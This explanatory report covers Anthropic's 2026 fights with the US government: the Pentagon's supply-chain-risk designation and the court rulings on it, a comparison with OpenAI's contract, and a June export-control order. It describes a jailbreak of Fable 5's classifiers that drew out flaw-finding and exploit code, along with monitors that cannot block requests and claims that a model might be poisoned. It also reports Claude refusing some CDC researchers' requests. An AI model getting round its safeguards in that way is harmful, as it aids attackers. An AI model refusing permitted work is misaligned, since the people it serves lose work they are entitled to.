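American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The fullest public account of the arrangement is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the government's actions against Anthropic.

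Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

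That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The objection to weapons might go away as Claude improved, but a better model would make the surveillance problem worse.

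Anthropic and the Pentagon seem to have come close to a deal. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, reconstructs the talks from public and private sources. The Pentagon offered to ensure human oversight of the AI system and to keep the ability to override or disable it, "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this wording would let the Pentagon escape the promise whenever it chose. In the last days the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of the phrase, but it insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. On this account, the main obstacle at the end was the analysis of this data, which the government can often buy without a warrant.

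On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that bars a supplier from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and the second implies that the Pentagon needs it.

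Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On Friday afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

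### What Anthropic could see, change or switch off

In court, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described under oath what the company can do once Claude Gov runs on a national security system. The government did not rebut his account, and Lin accepted it.

Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. It cannot read what users type. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change the answer. The delivered model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

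Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and part of that training carries over to Claude Gov and stays in the model after delivery. But Anthropic has to decide what the model will refuse before delivering it, without knowing the circumstances of later requests, and the Pentagon can reject a model that refuses too much.

Thezvi says instead that Claude Gov had separate filters that could refuse requests outright, and that Anthropic's engineers worked on site and could monitor queries. The sworn evidence deserves more weight, although Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control in court. Both accounts might be partly true if engineers saw some requests while helping users. But thezvi did not know whether the contract guaranteed the engineers that access, and if they see only what the customer shows them, they can hardly check whether it is following the usage limits.

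The government's first argument depended on Anthropic having much more control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, warned in a memo on 2 March that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the court that this was reasonably likely. A week later he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, and that the Pentagon's real concern was not access to the running model.

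Anthropic argued that it could not sabotage a model in use because it had no access to it. This was persuasive, but the same lack of access meant that Anthropic could not have detected or stopped a breach of its own limits. The closest thing to an operational veto in the evidence is Michael's recollection of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Even under that arrangement, no technical control would have prevented an officer from going ahead without calling.

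### The agreement OpenAI signed instead

OpenAI began negotiating with the Pentagon on a Wednesday and signed that Friday evening, according to thezvi. It published parts of the contract the next day and an amendment on 2 March, after Altman admitted that it had moved too fast. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

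The table compares Anthropic's arrangement, mostly as the court record describes it, with OpenAI's description of its own.

| Term | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | A usage policy with prohibited uses | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws", including through purchased personal data |
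| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On government or contractors' systems, which Anthropic cannot reach | In the cloud only, never on devices in the field |
| Filters | Trained refusals, and a monitor whose scores Anthropic cannot read | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
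| Developer's staff | Engineers on site, with unknown contractual rights | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances |
| Response to a breach | End the contract, with no way to shut down the delivered model | End the contract, and presumably block requests |

On paper, Anthropic's limits were stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where some rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes one of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The clause cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 2023, which supports this reading somewhat. But as the contract describes it, that directive requires testing of such weapons and does not prohibit them. The contract cites surveillance laws without specifying a version, and thezvi reports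 that almost all the lawyers who commented rejected OpenAI's reading.

The amendment of 2 March improved the surveillance terms and recorded that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, welcomed the new wording but showed how a hostile government lawyer might get round it. The lawyer could argue that searching purchased location records isn't "surveillance", because the word has a narrow meaning in intelligence law. The lawyer could also argue that a single query about who visited a particular mosque isn't "tracking" or "monitoring", because those words suggest continuing activity. The mosque argument is harder to answer than the one about surveillance, which looks strained because the amendment expressly mentions purchased data and would achieve little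 if it didn't cover such data.

If thezvi's account of the talks is right, the Pentagon agreed on Monday to a restriction on purchased data in its contract with OpenAI, after refusing Anthropic one the week before. Either the new clause restricts less than it appears to, or the Pentagon was more willing to accept such a limit from a supplier that had already agreed to "all lawful purposes".

### Does running the filters make the limits enforceable?

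OpenAI argues that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's because the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the filters, and its own cleared staff are involved. If the system works as described, OpenAI runs the deployment pipeline and could notice a pattern of forbidden requests, block them and update the filters without waiting for a court. According to the court record, Anthropic could do none of this with Claude Gov, which supports OpenAI's comparison. A developer may therefore restrain a customer more with a weaker clause it can enforce itself than with a strict clause that nobody can check.

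But cloud deployment alone does not put the developer in charge, because control depends on who operates the accounts, reads the logs and can change the filters on the classified network. Outside cloud companies also helped deploy Claude Gov, and Anthropic still could not see or stop any use of it. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters, but the clauses it published do not contain that right, and no outsider has confirmed how the system works in practice.

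The phrase "all lawful purposes" may also limit what the filters can block. Thezvi reports that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this wording because they believed it would make it unlawful to build filters that deliberately refuse lawful requests, though he was not sure they were right. OpenAI seems to expect the Pentagon to respect any refusal. If the contract doesn't settle whether the filters may refuse lawful requests, whoever runs them decides first, as Grossman and Hart's theory of residual control would predict. The Pentagon would then have to object afterwards, which favours OpenAI at least until an important request fails.

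Filters also have trouble recognising the forbidden uses. An analyst might upload a million phone locations and ask which phones often travel together. The request looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans, and whether or not a court has approved the search. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask which it is, but the government grants their clearances and can withdraw them. If they found a breach, they could not freely tell the public.

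OpenAI's contract allows its model to run only in the cloud, which OpenAI argues rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought this restriction made no difference because the model would run in the cloud anyway. The rule does exclude drones that need their own model to navigate after losing their radio link, but it doesn't exclude a system that picks targets in a data centre and transmits them to drones. Whether such a system is allowed depends on the wording of the rest of the contract.

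Finally, OpenAI would have to be willing to block its customer, perhaps during a military operation, after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the government to offer every developer the same terms, but neither step protects the company if the government decides that OpenAI's filters are a risk.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans before Lin in San Francisco, and the Section 4713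 designation before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation. The Pentagon could still choose to buy from another supplier. The government then removed the labels and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

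The D.C. Circuit, however, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them describing this as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Defence contractors therefore still could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts, according to MeriTalk.

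At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer argued that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" and might have embedded restrictions in Claude that the government did not know about. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

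On 27 August Lin made her decision final. She held that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government's main evidence was a memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael had written the risk assessment himself, although Pentagon rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, after the designation, he had emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors all business with Anthropic.

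In September the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to a summary in OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling*. This did not necessarily defy Lin, because the designation under Section 4713 was outside her case. The Pentagon had given itself until 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

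Five days before that deadline, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that the statute does not require bad intent. The key step, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, was to read "manipulate" broadly as "arrange, operate, or control", which covers a supplier's conduct whatever its motives. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Henderson dissented, arguing that this statute, too, requires malice.

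The two courts also read the same incidents differently. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority counted this as evidence that the model might fail soldiers when lives depended on it. Lin had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had fixed the problem promptly. The majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about one use of Claude, but the company had done nothing to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

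On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Section 4713 designation stands. Contractors have to remove Claude from Pentagon work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq, though many may do so sooner to avoid trouble.

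### Can a limit survive a customer that punishes it?

Anthropic never agreed to drop its two limits, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon broke them. But the limits did not prevent the military from using AI for the purposes Anthropic objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Within hours, it had one under an "all lawful purposes" clause. A limit in one supplier's contract restrains the customer only if other suppliers are worse or impose similar limits.

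Developers might have held out together against the Pentagon. In Weingast's model of constitutional limits, a group that resists a ruler alone ends up worse off, and something similar happened to Anthropic. OpenAI claimed to share both of Anthropic's red lines, and some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But thezvi reports that OpenAI believed competition law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms. The Pentagon could therefore negotiate with each developer separately.

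Anthropic stood to lose far more than the July 2025 agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. It told Lin that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because contractors and nervous businesses would leave as well. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about the dispute. Lin's injunction blocked most of the bans within a month. By the time the D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower designation, Anthropic was large enough to bear it. A smaller developer that depended on defence work would probably have signed.

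The government was also reluctant to lose Claude. It gave the Pentagon six months to switch, and in April officials discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, to find weaknesses in software. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying it. Anthropic's best bargaining power was its next model, because a delivered copy of Claude keeps working but soon falls behind. That power was limited because the government could put pressure on Anthropic in other ways, including the export-control order it issued on 12 June 2026.

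The government has a reasonable case for its position. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that elected leaders must answer for the conduct of war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. A commander has good reason not to rely on a model that might refuse an order. This justifies buying a different model, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. It is a weaker justification for Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude in non-military work.

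Anthropic's refusal to sign probably triggered the punishment, as the D.C. Circuit found, although Lin found that its public criticism did. There is some evidence for Lin's finding, since the Pentagon had worked under the limits without complaint and Michael's memo dates the rise in risk partly to Anthropic's statements in the press. But Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without penalty, and the punishment followed a deadline for accepting one clause. The public quarrel helps to explain why Hegseth went so far beyond what the law allowed. The cause matters to other developers considering such a limit, because a quieter company might keep the same limits safely if the criticism provoked the punishment, but staying quiet would not help if the refusal did.

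The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may also apply to OpenAI. The majority treated Anthropic as a risk because it had shaped the model before delivery and might supply updates, even though it had no control over the running copy. OpenAI says it runs the filters itself and can change them while the military is using the model, which gives it more ability to "arrange, operate, or control" than Anthropic had. OpenAI is protected because it agreed to "all lawful purposes" and has stayed on good terms with the Pentagon. If it ever used its filters to refuse something the Pentagon considered lawful, the government could cite the ruling against it.

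## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. The Pentagon's earlier supply-chain designation had restricted Claude mainly in defence work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the June order the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model.

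### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

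A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials of the Fable launch several times in advance and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested Fable and approved it days earlier.

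Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what followed. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call that White House officials had arranged with him for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did so that day. According to Axios, at least five other companies had contacted senior officials by Friday morning.

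On Friday officials pressed Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. One official told Axios these talks lasted hours. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. Dario Amodei refused. Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cited on 14 June. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

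### Amazon as investor, supplier and source

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to add up to $20 billion, according to GeekWire. It was also a major supplier to Anthropic, which trains and runs models on Amazon's chips, as The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* notes. Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers. By acting as the source of the report, Amazon put both its investment in Anthropic and its business with the company at risk. Fortune (2026) calculated on 16 June that more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter came from Anthropic.

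That makes a plot against Anthropic unlikely, though Amazon's motives remain unclear. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Amazon has said only that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks.

Amazon could have stopped Fable more directly as a supplier, by removing the model from its own cloud or trying to suspend the computing it supplies to Anthropic. No report suggests that Amazon did or threatened either. Removing Fable from Amazon's cloud would have achieved little, because people could still have reached the model through Anthropic, Google or Microsoft.

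The government had let the launch go ahead, as a poorly informed right holder does in Aghion and Tirole's model. Amazon, which had the skill to test the model and no obvious wish to see it fail, then gave officials information that provided a specific reason to object.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The timing makes it hard to believe that the call had no effect. But the National Security Agency had already been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan.

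The agency's distrust came from an earlier disagreement about who could use Mythos. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive the earlier version of the model. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. That would also explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 even though Amazon's report was about the safeguards on Fable.

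### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees and people living in the United States without permanent residence. Americans could still legally use both models.

However, Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. An account name or payment card doesn't establish citizenship, and foreign staff may use an American company's account. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic cut off access for everyone.

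HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online system. Applying was hardly practical for a mass-market service, and it would have taken longer than imposing the requirement did. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that BIS did not need their formal agreement to send the letter.

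*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the possibility that the worldwide shutdown also served a political purpose for Anthropic. The shutdown did make the order look drastic, and with more time Anthropic might have kept the models running for a few customers whose staff it could vet. But when the government partly relaxed the order two weeks later, it approved named organisations together with their foreign employees, so nobody had to check individuals. This suggests the original rule was unworkable for a service of this kind.

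The shutdown also met the request officials had made at 1 p.m. to take down both models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary reviews of new models but gave officials no power to stop a release. The licence requirement for foreigners led to the takedown indirectly, because the company couldn't separate them from other users.

The order also cut off people the government had little reason to fear. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence then.

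### Can using a hosted model count as an export?

The letter was an *"is informed" letter*, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something that didn't previously require one. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

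Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows BIS to require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual support. It is harder to explain why a risk from Chinese or Russian intelligence justified a licence requirement for a Canadian programmer. The government could argue that anyone abroad might pass on access, but that would justify controlling almost anything.

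The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows *interim controls* on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). One was whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that a neighbouring paragraph of the statute requires before officials identify a technology as emerging. Kessler later said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

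Both provisions apply only to exports. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in California shows secret chip designs to a Chinese colleague, the law treats the designs as exported to China. The government could apply this rule to an AI model in three ways.

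| What the government might control | Whom this would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular outputs, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who obtain those outputs | Officials must show that the output is needed to make or use some other controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | The user receives only answers |

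The June letter depends on the third approach, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a stretch. Fable's users, like those of any hosted model, never see its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and the three opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and it would have had little reason to do so if BIS already had that power.

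The government's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, in which a competitor asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. If enough answers allow someone to reproduce much of a model, giving them access is something like giving them the model. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes recover source code from an ordinary finished program, slowly and with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. Distillation also requires far more questions than a normal customer asks, so it would be a better reason to limit heavy use than to ban every foreign user.

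Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but his view is closer to the Harvard essay's than that phrase suggests. He also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. He thought export law fits weights most cleanly, but noted that controlling them would affect employees and not customers. To reach customers, the government could argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology.

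Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to infer its legal basis. The published text weakened the argument about the models' answers, because Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole and had not identified any controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use. The Harvard essay, written after the letter was published, therefore has the stronger case on this point. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also doubted that the order would survive a free-speech challenge, and told Fortune that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

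### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, gave the fullest public explanation of its case for the order. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, that Anthropic chose to keep selling it, and that the administration reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. Another official told Axios that no competing model posed the same threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos.

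Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, also produced the same exploit demonstration. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence does very little to prevent that work.

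Anthropic also explained why the jailbreak had succeeded without, in its view, exposing anything dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a technique that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable than ever before. The Amazon technique reached a task inside the margin, routine work of the kind people do to defend software.

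Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it ran the tests itself. The tests also covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. A technique that gets a harmless answer might lead a more determined user to something worse, and officials may have been worried about that. But outside experts mostly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read the report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the questions that normal defenders would ask. Andrew Morris, the founder of another firm, told the Wall Street Journal that the results were "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". Freifeld reported for Reuters on 15 June that more than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

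The government has not published its own evaluation. Kessler told Congress that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, carries out such evaluations. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers rated the safeguards highly, although their supposed weakness was used to justify the emergency order.

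Some people suspected the order was retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. It left out OpenAI, whose models had shown comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Sacks denied any connection. Retaliation doesn't explain very well why officials first asked for a repair, or why they relented within three weeks once they had one. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials saw a "lack of seriousness" in the company's response, which is a more convincing explanation. They may have wanted to establish that a developer must act on a government warning even if it disagrees about the danger.

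### Restoration, and what Anthropic promised

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and recorded that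 Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government had accepted safeguards that fell well short of unbreakable.

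Anthropic announced four commitments the same day:

1. It would give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's own technical staff would work alongside them.
2. It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell officials about them, and share new safeguards for independent testing. Officials would also see its reports on hostile users before publication.
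3. It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide a significant amount of compute for government testing and research.
4. It would work with the government and other developers towards a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

No federal statute required any of this. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so the first commitment partly extends an existing practice. The compute, the dedicated staff and the early look at reports go further. But these are promises in a company announcement, with no stated penalty for breaking them, and Anthropic decides how much compute counts as significant.

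The government probably gained more from showing that it was willing to act. Before June, developers could doubt that it would treat a hosted model as an export, or that it would cut off allies and American businesses. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary process. A person familiar with the June events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, which is some evidence that the threat influenced other developers too.

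A licensing law would normally say what an applicant has to prove, but in June nobody outside the government knew what Anthropic had to prove to get the order lifted. The members of Congress had asked Lutnick which criteria he would use. Without known criteria, Anthropic had to find out in negotiation what would satisfy him, which left him free to ask for more than a repair. The company has since begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would make a similar order harder to justify, but the Commerce Department would not be obliged to use it.

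### The lawsuit, and why Anthropic did not bring one

On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion is a Californian company that makes software for lawyers. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied to them. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the company's claim that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously". Legion argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute and asked the judge to set it aside. It planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement during the case.

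The government withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case (Sawicki, 7 July 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No court had ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export, so the Commerce Department can send another developer the same kind of letter and may be able to withdraw it before a judge decides.

Anthropic's behaviour on 12 June is the best evidence of what a formal order adds to a request. That afternoon it refused a request to take the models down. That evening it obeyed a letter with practically the same effect, although it had not changed its mind about the danger. The main difference was that Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic also could not have hidden a refusal, since anyone with an account could see whether Fable was running. Its cloud partners would also have had good reason to stop serving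 the models.

Anthropic could have obeyed the order while suing, as it had in March over the Pentagon's designation. But even the partial injunction it won then took 17 days, and the export order lasted only 18. A lawsuit would probably not have restored Fable any sooner, and it might have harmed its talks with the only people who could restore it quickly.

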